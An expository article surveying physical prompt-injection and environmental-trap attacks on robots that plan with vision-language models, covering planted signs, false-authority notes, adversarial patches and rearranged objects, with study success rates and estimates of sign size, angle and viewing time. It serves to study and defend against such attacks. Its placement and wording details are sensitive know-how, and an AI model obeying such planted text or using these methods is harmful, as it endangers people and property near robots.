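# Attacks planted in a place that affect every robot passing through it

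## What a location-bound attack on robots is

A location-bound attack on robots uses something left in a place, such as a sign, a printed pattern or an arrangement of objects, to act on whichever robots come there. In an invented example, delivery robots from two companies use the same hospital corridor, one fleet carrying medicines and the other linen. Someone tapes a notice to the wall at the height of the robots' cameras, saying that the ward ahead is closed and that robots should leave their loads in a side room. A medicine robot reads the notice and leaves its load there, and an hour later a linen robot does the same. The attacker never touched either robot or broke into a computer, and may not know that two companies are involved. The notice is the planted object, and each robot that does what the attacker wanted is a hit. Researchers have tested several parts of this scenario, though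 mostly with one robot at a time, or with photographs and no moving robot.

### From the camera to the motors

Many older robots would not respond to the notice. A traditional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed, and later robots use geometric maps to plan routes around obstacles, but neither kind interprets text. That changed when makers began to build large general-purpose AI models into robots. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, describes a robot's work as a chain of modules. Perception turns the state of the surroundings, $s_t$, into an observation, $o_t = P(s_t)$. Planning takes the user's instruction $u$ and the observations so far and produces a plan, $p_t = G(u, o_{\leq t})$. A policy module turns the observations and plan into an action, $a_t = \Pi(o_{\leq t}, p_t)$, and further modules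 turn the action into motor commands.

In the corridor, $u$ might be an order to take a tray to ward 6. The person who puts up the notice changes $s_t$ but leaves the order, the models and the motors as the companies set them up. The robot's plan depends on its observations as well as the order, so a notice on the wall can change where the robot goes.

Many of these robots plan with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Given a camera image and a task, it can list steps for ordinary control software to carry out. A vision-language-action model (VLA) handles both planning and policy by turning camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

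Writing is often useful to such robots, so makers would make them less useful by telling them to ignore all of it. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026), a benchmark of how well VLAs follow visual cues, proposes a system of signs for robots in hospitals, warehouses and public buildings. Its eight categories cover such matters as which objects a robot may handle and where it should charge. On the road, a worker's hand-held sign may be the only source of a safety-critical instruction. The notice in the corridor exploits the same ability to read signs.

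### Words, patterns and arrangements

The notice is a case of indirect prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material that a model reads during its task and that its user did not give. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) separates this from direct injection, where the attacker corrupts the task itself, for example through a compromised task queue. In the indirect case the task arrives intact and the hostile text comes in with the observations, from a notice on a counter, a label on an appliance or a sign on a wall. (The experiments there fed the text straight to the model, without a camera having to read it, so the success rates are an upper bound.)

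An attack can succeed even when the model detects the conflict between the note and the order. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note, and asked VLMs to plan a sorting task from the photographs. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note, so the model had processed the text and used it as a reason to act.

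Text can also mislead a robot without containing a command. In *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots that fetch objects, the attacker puts a sticker naming the requested object on a different one, and the robot's vision system identifies the mislabeled object as the requested one.

An adversarial patch, by contrast, is a printed pattern computed to disturb a vision model. It is usually meaningless to people and depends on how the model processes shapes and colors. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) argue in *CHAI* that patches are hard to use against robots whose models issue commands as text, because the size of the patch, the viewing angle and the surroundings all limit its effect. Readable words are less affected by these limits, but passers-by can read them too.

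An attacker can also set a trap by rearranging furniture and boxes, without printing anything. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) rearranged the objects already present so that the thing to be removed was holding up something heavy, then gave robots ordinary instructions such as "clear the desk". Across five robot control models, these layouts raised the rate of hazardous actions to an average of 83.4%. As a control, the team also built harmless layouts that looked just as unusual, with the heavy object beside its support instead of on top. They name homes, hospitals and warehouses as places where other people could set such traps. Their robots were handling objects, so extending the result to a robot that only drives past a pile of boxes is a guess.

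Experiments of this kind report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended result occurs, but they define a trial in very different ways. Samarakoon and colleagues count one answer to one photograph as a trial. Over 1,800 attack trials per model, they found success rates of 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Liu and colleagues count a pair of runs as a trial, and the attack succeeds only if the robot finishes safely in the normal layout and causes a hazard in the altered one. Neither rate is the chance that an attack will succeed on a robot moving down a corridor, because that robot must first have the notice in view, large enough and for long enough to read, and then carry out the altered plan without other software or a person stopping it.

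### Four properties

An attack is location-bound if someone plants it in a place without targeting a particular robot, it stays there, it needs no access to any robot's software, and it can affect robots regardless of who owns them.

In a location-bound attack, the attacker chooses a spot, and the robots' own routes determine which of them encounter the object placed there. A sign held up to one particular robot is not location-bound, even if the words on it are identical. Burbano and colleagues give the example of a police drone searching for a getaway car while a person on the ground holds up a sign telling it to do something else. That person can see the drone, wait for the right moment, tilt the sign and try again. Someone who tapes a notice to a wall and leaves can do none of this, and must choose in advance wording and a position that will work for robots approaching at different heights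 and angles. The same paper also describes a location-bound attack, in which an attacker who owns a rooftop leaves a message there for drones looking for somewhere to land.

An object planted once can affect several robots if it stays in place. Its dwell time is how long it remains there before someone removes it or it stops working. Burbano and colleagues also consider a removable display whose message the attacker deletes after the attack, which hides the evidence but means the message can't affect later robots. Reading a notice doesn't change it, so the same notice can affect many robots, but some objects work only once. In the layouts of Liu and colleagues, the trap had to stand undisturbed for 30 seconds of simulation without the robot's action, so it can remain in place until a robot arrives, but it no longer works once a robot has pulled away the support and the heavy object has fallen.

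The attacker needs no password, wireless connection or contact with the robot, but does need some knowledge of it. In *CHAI*, the attacker knows the robot's general task and the standing instructions given to its model, and may practice on the same model beforehand. In *Not What You Asked For*, the attacker needs to know much less, only that robots in the building fetch things like cups or bottles.

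A planted object can affect robots regardless of who owns them. This most clearly separates it from a network break-in. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of four models from the Chinese maker Unitree. The flaw gives an attacker complete control, and an attack using it could spread by itself from one robot to the next within radio range. It would not affect another maker's robot in the same room. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) covers a similar case with Shark robot vacuums, where an attacker could use a digital certificate taken from one machine to command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. A researcher who watched one region for a day saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers, so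 owners did not have to install anything.

So a break-in can reach machines hundreds of miles apart if they share a flaw, and the maker can often stop it everywhere with one fix. The notice in the hospital can affect only robots that come down the corridor, but it may affect both companies' robots, and neither company can remove it by updating software. Each could at best teach its own robots to ignore it. The most similar attack in computer security is probably the watering-hole attack, in which the attacker compromises a website that the intended victims visit.

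### Traffic cones and a salt circle

Two events from before robots could read show what does and does not count as a location-bound attack. In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling driverless taxis in San Francisco to protest the city's use as a testing ground. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people running up to a car, checking that it was empty and setting an orange traffic cone on its hood. The car flashed its lights and stood still until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times, and Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reported that it also posted a video on TikTok showing how. The method needed no software and worked on the cars of both companies then operating in the city, Waymo and Cruise.

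But the activists targeted individual cars, and each one they stopped needed another cone and another run into the street. A reporter from Mission Local went along on 8 July 2023, when four people met at about 9:30 in the evening and found their third and last target at 10:40. By their own figures that summer, Waymo and Cruise together had about 400 cars on the streets at night. A cone left standing in a traffic lane would have been a location-bound attack, and it might have worked. KQED quotes Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, who had found in open-source data that ordinary objects on the road can make self-driving software halt or swerve, partly because its programmers make it so cautious. Wan's findings did not concern Waymo or Cruise specifically.

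James Bridle's artwork *Autonomous Trap 001* came closer to the idea. On 14 March 2017, on Mount Parnassus in Greece, Bridle used several kilos of salt to draw a circle around a car, with a solid line on the inside and a dashed line on the outside. Under road-marking rules, a driver may cross from the dashed side but not from the solid side, so a car that obeys the lines can enter the circle but not leave it. The circle has all four properties: it does not require a particular car, lasts until the salt washes away, involves no software and would affect every make in the same way.

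It is uncertain whether the trap would work. ZKM's *Autonomous Trap 001*, a museum's text on the work, describes a vehicle that cannot leave without breaking its own programming. Bridle was more modest in an interview, VICE's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*. Bridle did not own a self-driving car, and the one in the picture was a research vehicle for a home-made project. Bridle's remark that "I wouldn't entirely trust what I've built" applied to the trap as well. The photograph therefore illustrates a principle rather than documenting a driverless car being caught.

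### The research so far, and the record outside it

Academic work began at about the same time as the salt circle. Samarakoon and colleagues trace it to the adversarial patches of Brown and colleagues in 2017 and to the stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues altered in 2018 so that image classifiers misread them. In 2021 Goh and colleagues showed that words placed over a picture could override a vision model's recognition of what the picture showed. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection against software that reads text. *CHAI* combined these ideas in 2025, using printed signs to give commands to a small robotic car. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* presents that project as the first academic study of such attacks on machines that act in the physical world.

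Few such attacks have been reported outside the laboratory. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press, reports that a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, using only input to its standard camera and microphone. In one demonstration, a printed code carrying an instruction to run at a person and jump changed the robot's behavior, but this was the team's own test and not something the public encountered on a street. *Delivery robots are under attack*, a radio item from November 2026, lists kicks and blockades against sidewalk robots, all by people standing next to them. KQED mentions dozens of confused driverless cars crowding into one San Francisco cul-de-sac. A single place did affect many vehicles in that case, but the account gives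 no evidence of an attacker or of an object that drew them in.

News coverage up to early December 2026 has reported no case of a planted sign, pattern or arrangement misleading working robots outside an experiment or demonstration. This is limited evidence of safety. The new public database of robot flaws that Modern Robotics & A.I. describes has 1,134 assessed records, but it covers weaknesses in products, not attacks. If a planted notice made a delivery robot leave medicines in the wrong room, the staff would most likely report a faulty robot, and whoever took the notice down might never connect it to the error.

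## How one fixed object can mislead robot after robot

The medicine robot may reach the notice in the hospital corridor at noon with its camera at waist height, while the linen robot may reach it at night, from the other end and with different instructions. To mislead both, the notice has to work from views and for tasks that the attacker can't foresee. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, with one robot or one set of images at a time, so any claim about many robots passing the same object has to combine their results.

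### One sign for many views

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) described an early attack that used no words in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*. They changed the surfaces and shapes of objects in simulated rooms to mislead a program that moved through the rooms and answered questions about them. The program saw each object several times on its way, so a change fitted to a single image might fail a step later. The team therefore computed each change over five viewpoints around the object, all one meter away.

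CHAI applies the same idea to readable signs. Burbano and colleagues, who presented it at a conference on machine-learning security in 2026, assume that the attacker knows the general scene but not the exact image the robot will take. The attacker collects several images and looks for one sign that works on as many of them as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(p, g(I_i; \pi)) = y_i\right]$$

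Here $I_1$ to $I_n$ are the $n$ images the attacker has, $f$ is the robot's VLM, and $p$ is the text the VLM receives with each image, which consists of its standing instructions and its task. $\pi$ stands for everything the attacker can decide about the sign, both its words and its appearance, such as the colors of the letters and the background. $g(I_i; \pi)$ is image number $i$ with that sign inserted, and $y_i$ is the output the attacker wants for it, such as choosing the wrong roof. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the model gives that output and 0 if it doesn't. The sum therefore counts the images on which a sign works, and $\max_\pi$ picks the sign with the highest count. Dividing the count by $n$ gives the attack success rate on those images.

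Nobody can try every possible sign, so a language model first proposes a short list of phrases, and a search program then tests them in different colors. The search program needs only the outputs of the robot's model, not its inner workings.

Burbano and colleagues compared signs fitted to a single image with signs designed to work across many views. In their landing task, a drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded one. They varied the drone's height, distance and camera angle at random, designed the signs on simulated images of two buildings in one city, and tested them on images of buildings in various cities. A sign fitted to a single image misled GPT-4o in 84.35% of cases on that image but only 48.44% on the new scenes. The general sign succeeded in 72.75% of cases on the images used to design it and 71.38% on the new ones. For an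 attacker who plants a sign and leaves, the general sign would therefore succeed about 23 percentage points more often on views that nobody could foresee, though about 12 points less often on a view known in advance.

This test is harder than the hospital corridor, where only the robot's viewpoint changes, but easier in that software inserted the signs into the images, so they had no creases or glare. The team ran the same comparison on two more tasks, finding a particular police car from a drone and driving through city streets, and on a second model, InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights anyone can download. The table gives success rates in percent.

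| Task | Model | New images, no sign | Images used for the design | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0.00 | 72.75 | 71.38 |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 21.88 | 66.43 | 52.22 |
| Finding a police car | GPT-4o | 0.00 | 92.00 | 91.00 |
| Finding a police car | InternVL | 15.00 | 92.50 | 66.50 |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.08 | 81.78 | 81.92 |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.08 | 54.74 | 51.25 |

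The signs mislead GPT-4o almost as often on new images, but their success rate against InternVL falls by up to 26 points. In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even with no sign in view, so the sign added only about 18 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, a model that can read signs from more positions is also easier to mislead from those positions.

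A sign's words matter more than its looks. In the landing task, poorly chosen words in the best colors misled GPT-4o 6.30% of the time. Well-chosen words in a plain design misled it 25.50% of the time, and well-chosen words in the best colors 72.75%. In the police-car task, well-chosen words in a plain design were enough to reach 86.54%. The meaning of a phrase doesn't change with the camera's position, which may be why a general sign carries over so well.

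When the team added artificial rain to the new landing images, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o stayed at 72%. They also had a simulated drone fly the whole approach. It always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign. Every run replayed the same flight path, so this result shows that the sign kept working as the drone got closer, but not whether it would work on drones coming from other directions.

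The tests closest to a planted object used printed signs and a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle stood in its way, so the right decision was to stop, but the attacker wanted it to drive on. Burbano and colleagues took photographs from the vehicle's camera while varying the lighting and the positions of the obstacle and the sign. GPT-4o's decision was to drive on in 87.76% of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 92.50% with the sign off to the side, and 4.28% with no sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 54.29%, 42.14% and 17.40%. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to proceed.

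The sheet at the side better represents a location-bound attack because it doesn't travel with anything. Its success with GPT-4o suggests that a sign can change how a robot responds to an obstacle without covering it. But the team ran the design process for each of the two models, so these figures don't show whether a single sheet would mislead both.

### One sign for many tasks

In CHAI's formula the text $p$ is the same for every image. That suits an attacker who knows what the robot is doing, but the notice in the corridor will meet robots with orders that nobody outside the hospital has heard. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, designed an attack for that situation, which they call PPIA. Their attacker can't see the order or try anything out on the robot, and knows little more than the name of the system. The aim is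 to find

$$\max_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x \oplus t, p), y^*)\right]$$

where $t$ is the text on the sign, $x$ is what the robot's camera sees, and $x \oplus t$ is the same view with the sign in it. The order $p$ now varies over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible orders, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $\mathcal{L}$ scores how well the model's output matches the outcome $y^*$ that the attacker wants. CHAI looks for a sign that works on average over views, and PPIA for one that works on average over orders.

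PPIA does this by leaving the order out of the text. The sign carries a command to drop the current task and give a fixed response, such as stopping, which applies equally to a robot carrying linen and one carrying medicines. This also limits what the attacker can achieve, because a more specific command, such as leaving the load in a side room, applies only to robots that carry one.

The team chose the text by having a language model write many candidates, pasting them into pictures at random sizes and positions, and keeping the one that a freely available model read most accurately. A second freely available model then predicted which parts of a scene tend to draw a vision system's attention. On a real vehicle, the same sign scored 70%, 82% and 87% at three spots in one scene, and the highest score was at the spot where the predicted attention was greatest.

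The wording was based on a small trial with four chatbots. Ling and colleagues told ChatGPT, Claude, Doubao and Gemini that their name was Nova and asked them to count the stoplights in a picture. The picture also contained a written instruction to ignore all others and answer "No". When the instruction was addressed to nobody, ChatGPT and Claude obeyed it, while Doubao and Gemini went on counting. All four ignored it when it was addressed to Bob and obeyed it when it was addressed to Nova.

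PPIA's signs therefore address the robot by name, and by default every model in the main experiments was named Nova. This could work against the attacker in a building with several fleets. If the medicine robots and the linen robots have different names, a notice addressed to the first fleet would probably not affect the second, just as the text addressed to Bob had no effect. A notice without a name could affect both fleets, but in the trial it worked on only two of four models. A notice with several names might work on both fleets, but that is a guess, and the trial used only one picture.

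The main experiments covered ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all now about two years old or older. The team used two simulators, one of city streets and one of indoor rooms, and wrote more than 100 orders of three kinds: answering questions, planning tasks and navigating. The attack succeeded at least 70% of the time in 47 of the 60 combinations of model, simulator and kind of order. Its success rate against GPT-4o never fell below 88%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant, with rates of 16% to 35%, perhaps because it is worse at reading text in images. The kind of order sometimes made a large difference. In the city, GPT-4o mini followed the sign in 20% of cases when answering a question and in 92% when planning a task.

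These rates are probably somewhat too high, because Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the model's output contained the word the attacker wanted. An answer that mentioned the sign's command and then rejected it would also count.

An attacker may be able to infer something about a robot's task from the place where it works. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows the kind of scene, such as a staircase or an exit sign, but not the question the model will be asked. The attacker picks a text that works across the questions people are likely to ask there. The team printed these texts, placed them indoors and took more than 200 photographs with smart glasses. They then tested 12 models on the photographs, most of them newer than the models in the PPIA tests.

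The attacks succeeded much less often and far less consistently. Text meant to reverse the direction of an exit worked every time on Qwen3-VL-235B, a large Chinese model, and never on GPT-4o or either of two Claude models. On a real vehicle, PPIA had misled GPT-4o in 95% of navigation trials. Several differences could explain the gap, including that the sample texts from Li and colleagues don't address the model by name, and that the team counted a wrong direction as a success only if the model didn't attribute its answer to the sign. GPT-4o's rate can vary drastically with the wording and the scoring, so no single figure should be treated as a property of the model.

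### How large the sign must look

A sign also has to look large enough in the camera image. Ling and colleagues put their text on a carrier, such as a paper bag, and varied how much of the image the carrier filled. The table gives success rates in percent for six of their models, first in the city simulation and then in the indoor one.

| Model | 13% of the image | 9% | 5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
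| GPT-4o | 92 / 98 | 92 / 98 | 84 / 73 | 8 / 38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 72 / 69 | 4 / 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 / 98 | 22 / 88 | 0 / 31 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 98 / 98 | 68 / 98 | 22 / 39 | 0 / 13 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 88 / 98 | 28 / 98 | 8 / 36 | 0 / 12 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 91 / 93 | 24 / 69 | 8 / 17 | 0 / 0 |

The size at which success collapses differs by model. The two GPT models followed most signs that filled 5% of the image, but their success rate dropped sharply between 5% and 3%. The other four followed between 0% and 39% of signs at the 5% size, and in the city scenes three of them followed fewer than 30% even at the 9% size. Ten volunteers rated the text's readability 4 out of 5 at the 5% size and 2 at the 3% size, so most of the models stopped following the text before people had much trouble reading it. As two robots approach the same sheet, it may start to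 work on one well before it works on the other.

Tilting the text matters less, and a notice that hangs slightly crooked would be almost as effective. The attack succeeded between 51% and 84% of the time with the text turned by 20 degrees, and between 34% and 65% at 45 degrees, although people could still read it easily.

The angle from which the camera sees the sign is a more serious problem for the attack. Ling and colleagues call their attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint, and their figures support this up to 20 degrees. On the real vehicle, success rates ranged from 67% to 99% at 20 degrees, 53% to 82% at 45 degrees, and 3% to 31% at 60 degrees. Most of the simulated tests at 60 degrees had much higher success rates.

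For the notice in the hospital corridor, those last figures matter most. A robot with a single forward-facing camera whose view is 69 degrees wide sees at most 34.5 degrees to either side. As it drives down the corridor, it therefore sees a sheet taped flat to the side wall only at angles of at least 55.5 degrees from straight on. Such a sheet would mislead few of these robots, whereas one on a door at the end of the corridor would face them as they approach. Robots with side cameras would be an exception, because they could see the sheet on the wall straight on as they pass.

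In the real-vehicle tests, the attack's success also depended on the surroundings and on the object that carried the text. Darkness did little to weaken the attack, which had success rates between 55% and 97% at night. Success fell to between 25% and 55% on uneven grass, where the vehicle shook and its images blurred. Hospital and warehouse floors are smooth, so blur would probably protect sidewalk robots more than indoor ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the text in 98% of cases when it was on a paper bag but in 43% when it was on a sheet on the wall, and Llama 3.2 90B almost never followed it on a screen.

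### How long a passing robot has the sign in view

These thresholds allow a rough estimate of viewing time. Intel gives the color camera in its D400 series, a line of depth cameras, a view of about 69 degrees by 42 degrees. At a distance of $d$ meters such a camera sees an area $2d\tan 34.5° \approx 1.37d$ wide and $2d\tan 21° \approx 0.77d$ high, or about $1.06d^2$ square meters. An A3 sheet, which is twice the size of an ordinary A4 page, measures 0.297 by 0.42 meters and has an area of 0.125 square meters. If it faces the camera squarely, it fills this share of the image:

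$$\frac{0.125}{1.06\,d^2} \approx \frac{0.118}{d^2}$$

The share reaches 5% when the robot is about 1.5 meters away. A robot driving toward the sheet at 1 meter per second then has about 1.5 seconds before it gets there.

The sheet appears at a usable size for 1.5 seconds, so whether the robot's planner receives a usable image of it depends on how often the planner gets images. RealSense's *Stereo Depth Camera D435* lists 30 color images a second for one camera in the series, which would give about 45 usable images of the sheet. A large VLM that plans the robot's next steps may receive far fewer of them. If it gets one image every 5 seconds, and the robot's arrival is unrelated to that timing, the chance that an image falls within the 1.5 seconds is 1.5 divided by 5, or 30%.

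More generally, if the usable distance is $d$, the robot's speed is $v$ and the time between looks is $T$, the chance that the planner sees the sign is $d/(vT)$, up to a maximum of 1. At half the speed, the planner would see the sign six times in ten. Doubling the sign's area would increase the usable distance to 2.2 meters and raise the chance at the original speed to a little over four in ten. A planner that looks every second would see the sign every time, as would a VLA that processes new images continuously as the robot moves.

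The estimate's 5% limit fits only two of the six models, both of them GPT models. For a model that needs the sheet to fill 9% of the image, the usable distance shrinks to about 1.1 meters and the chance to a little over two in ten. Success also falls off gradually, not at a sharp limit. The estimate assumes that the sheet is straight ahead, that nobody walks in front of it and that the robot keeps a steady speed until it reaches the sheet. A robot that turns off earlier or passes to one side has less time to read the sign. The estimate also assumes that one look is enough to read it, and even then the attack can fail because the model may ignore the text.

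Measured ranges fall on both sides of the 1.5 meters. In the vehicle tests of Ling and colleagues, attacks succeeded 50% to 89% of the time at 3 meters and 5% to 36% of the time at 5 meters. A working range of 3 meters would double the viewing time and raise the chance to about six in ten. Li and colleagues found shorter ranges with smart glasses, and distance mattered more than light or angle. GPT-4o followed the text in 26% of cases at 1 meter, 24% at 1.5 meters, 5% at 2 meters and none at 2.5 meters. Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67% at 1 meter to 29% at 2.5 meters. Print size differed between the studies, so the distances aren't directly comparable, but both studies suggest that an ordinary sheet of paper works over a few meters at most.

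Waiting changes the numbers more than any of these refinements. If a robot waits for 30 seconds in front of an elevator, with the sheet facing it from 1.5 meters away, the same slow planner would see the sheet six times. Places where robots stop, such as elevators, doors and charging points, are therefore likely to matter more than places where they keep moving, although the experiments on signs haven't compared the two.

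### What is left after a hit

Robots don't change a notice by reading it, but a successful attack can still interfere with later ones. If the text makes robots stop where they are, the first may block the next one's view of the notice. If the text makes them leave their loads in the wrong place, such as a side room, the growing pile will eventually attract someone's attention.

A printed pattern is as reusable as a sign, but it may have little effect. Burbano and colleagues also computed an adversarial patch for the landing task, this time with full access to the inner workings of another model, LLaVA-V1.6. A patch that filled 5.5% of the image raised the rate of wrong landings from 0% to 10%. A patch that filled 64%, too large to hang discreetly, raised it only to 40%. They tested one patch method on one model, and patches may work better against robots that turn images directly into movements.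 Against robots that plan in words, a readable sign is far more effective than a patch of the same size.

Attacks that rearrange objects are the exception, because they often work only once. For the November 2026 *EnvTrap* study, Liu and colleagues (not the 2020 team) built 143 scene templates, each with a normal layout, a trap and a harmless control. The attacker could move objects by up to half a meter but could not add any, change the command given to the robot or touch its software. The team kept a set of scenes only if the robot's ordinary action caused the hazard in the trap but not in the other two layouts, and five volunteers found the layouts plausible.

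The rate of hazardous actions in the trap layouts averaged about 83% across the five robot control models, ranging from 78.6% to 92.9%. The average was 74% by the team's stricter measure, which also requires a safe run in the normal layout. In the control layouts the rate was never above 1.4%, so an odd-looking scene was not enough to cause the failures. The models found the right object every time, but between 82.9% and 90.0% of their actions were identical in the normal and trap layouts.

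Ten volunteers who looked at 30 of the scenes, together with the robot's order, distinguished safe scenes from hazardous ones with 95.7% accuracy. On physical robots running three of the models, the traps worked in 82.4% of 420 trials, while the controls caused harm in 1.2%. Those robots were not very capable, completing only 59% of the tasks in the normal layout.

A stack of objects works as a trap only once, because it has to be rebuilt after it falls. The same is true of traps in which a microwave door sweeps a nearby object off the counter or an arm knocks over something in its path. To catch a second robot, the attacker would have to come back and set the objects up again, after a crash that someone may have noticed. Some hazards in the study could work more than once. A hot pan stays hot after one robot has put plastic in it, so another robot with a similar order could repeat the mistake.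 But the experiment's rules let the attacker move objects and not switch on a stove, so this kind of trap works only if something is already hot.

Liu and colleagues also trained a VLM to act as a guard. It uses the scene and the robot's next action to predict the consequences, and blocks the action if it predicts harm. In simulation, the guard cut the average rate of hazardous actions from 83.4% to 7.2%, while the success rate in normal layouts fell from 87.1% to 82.0%. On physical robots, it cut the hazardous action rate from 82.4% to 19.5%. It was least effective when an obstacle stood in the arm's path, with 35% to 50% of those runs still ending in a collision. The team also had GPT-5 generate two hazards that were not in the guard's training data, and the guard cut the rate for these from 84.2% to 24.2%.

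In a building with several fleets, a robot with such a guard would decline to pull out the supporting object and leave the stack standing, so a later robot without a guard could still bring it down.

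## Whether robots running different models fall for the same object

The medicine robot and the linen robot may run models from different developers, so a notice that misleads one may have no effect on the other. Every robot that passes a planted object can see it, but how many do what the attacker wants depends on transfer, meaning whether an attack that works on one model also works on another. Several teams have tested the same text or pattern on between three and twelve models. The results differ so much between models that the average is a poor guide to how any one robot will respond.

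### Twenty notes and three models

The closest comparison for readable notes is the table-sorting experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues. The right answer was always to put a fruit in the blue basket. The team printed 20 hostile notes, five each of four kinds, and placed each at the same spot below the baskets. Some looked like ordinary labels, such as one marking a collection point. Others gave a new sorting rule, claimed to come from an operator, a safety procedure or the robot's own system, or contradicted the order. A twenty-first note carried a harmless greeting.

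The team photographed each note in three arrangements of the table and gave the models three versions of the order. One named only the blue basket, another also named the fruit, and the last included the whole sorting rule. Testing each combination ten times on each of three models took 21 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 5,670 trials. The greeting never caused a hit, so text in the picture wasn't enough by itself to mislead the models. The hostile notes succeeded more than five times as often with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as with Qwen3-VL-32B, but the kind of note mattered at least as much as the model. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three orders.

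| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New sorting rule | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| False authority | 72.2 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Contradiction of the order | 29.1 | 34.9 | 7.3 |

Ordinary labels never worked on any model. New sorting rules worked only when the order already contained a rule for the note to replace, and Gemini then followed them 38% of the time. More detailed orders therefore made two of the models more vulnerable. Overall, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 19.2% of the time with the shortest order and 31.8% with the full rule, while the rate for Gemini rose from 21.3% to 41.2%. The arrangement of the table made little difference.

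Some notes worked on all three models. A false operator override averaged 80% across them, and a note forbidding the correct basket averaged 67%. Even Qwen must have followed the override in at least about 40% of trials, because if the other two models had followed it every time, they would have contributed only 67 of the 80 points. The override must therefore have caused around 40 of Qwen's 90 hits.

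Other notes worked far more often on some models than on others. A false system update succeeded in 86% of trials with GPT-4o, 68% with Gemini and 2% with Qwen. A note telling the robot to move a carrot instead worked every time on Gemini with two of the three orders, and never on GPT-4o or Qwen. The hospital corridor notice, which says that a ward is closed, is probably most like a false calibration notice that said the blue basket was out of use. The calibration notice succeeded 89% of the time with GPT-4o, 82% with Gemini and 3% with Qwen. If those rates carried over to a corridor, which nobody has tested, a fleet running Qwen would deliver its loads almost as usual while the other company's robots filled the side room.

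### Why Qwen resisted

Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention. In most trials, its stated reasoning didn't mention the note. They report that when it did, Qwen complied 100% of the time, like the other two models. On this account, Qwen is no better than the others at judging whose instructions to follow, and a more conspicuous note might make it comply more often.

Only the first half of this explanation fits their figures. Of Qwen's 1,800 attack trials, 90 succeeded. In 20.2% of the 1,710 failures, or about 345 trials, the model mentioned the note and explicitly rejected it. So Qwen mentioned the note in about 435 trials and obeyed it in 90 of them, or 21%. The 100% appears instead to be the share of successful attacks in which the model mentioned the note.

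By the same calculation, GPT-4o mentioned the note in about 35% of trials and obeyed it in 77% of those, while Gemini mentioned it in about 50% and obeyed it in 58% of those. Qwen mentioned the notes less often than either model and rejected them more often when it did, so a larger or brighter note might help the attacker less than the team expects. These counts come from a keyword search of the models' own short explanations, and a model can take account of a note without mentioning it.

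### More models, and newer ones

The smart-glasses study by Li and colleagues tested 12 models on the same photographs, so it reasonably approximates different robots passing the same sheets of paper. Three of its tasks resemble what a mobile robot has to do. In one, the printed text is meant to make the model refuse to analyze the scene. In the other two, the text reverses the direction of an exit or presents a staircase as flat ground. The success rates in the table are percentages and are consistent with about 26 photographs per model and task.

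| Model | Refusal | Wrong exit | Hidden stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 23 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 27 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 31 | 69 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 42 | 96 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31 | 77 | 100 |
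| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 4 | 19 |

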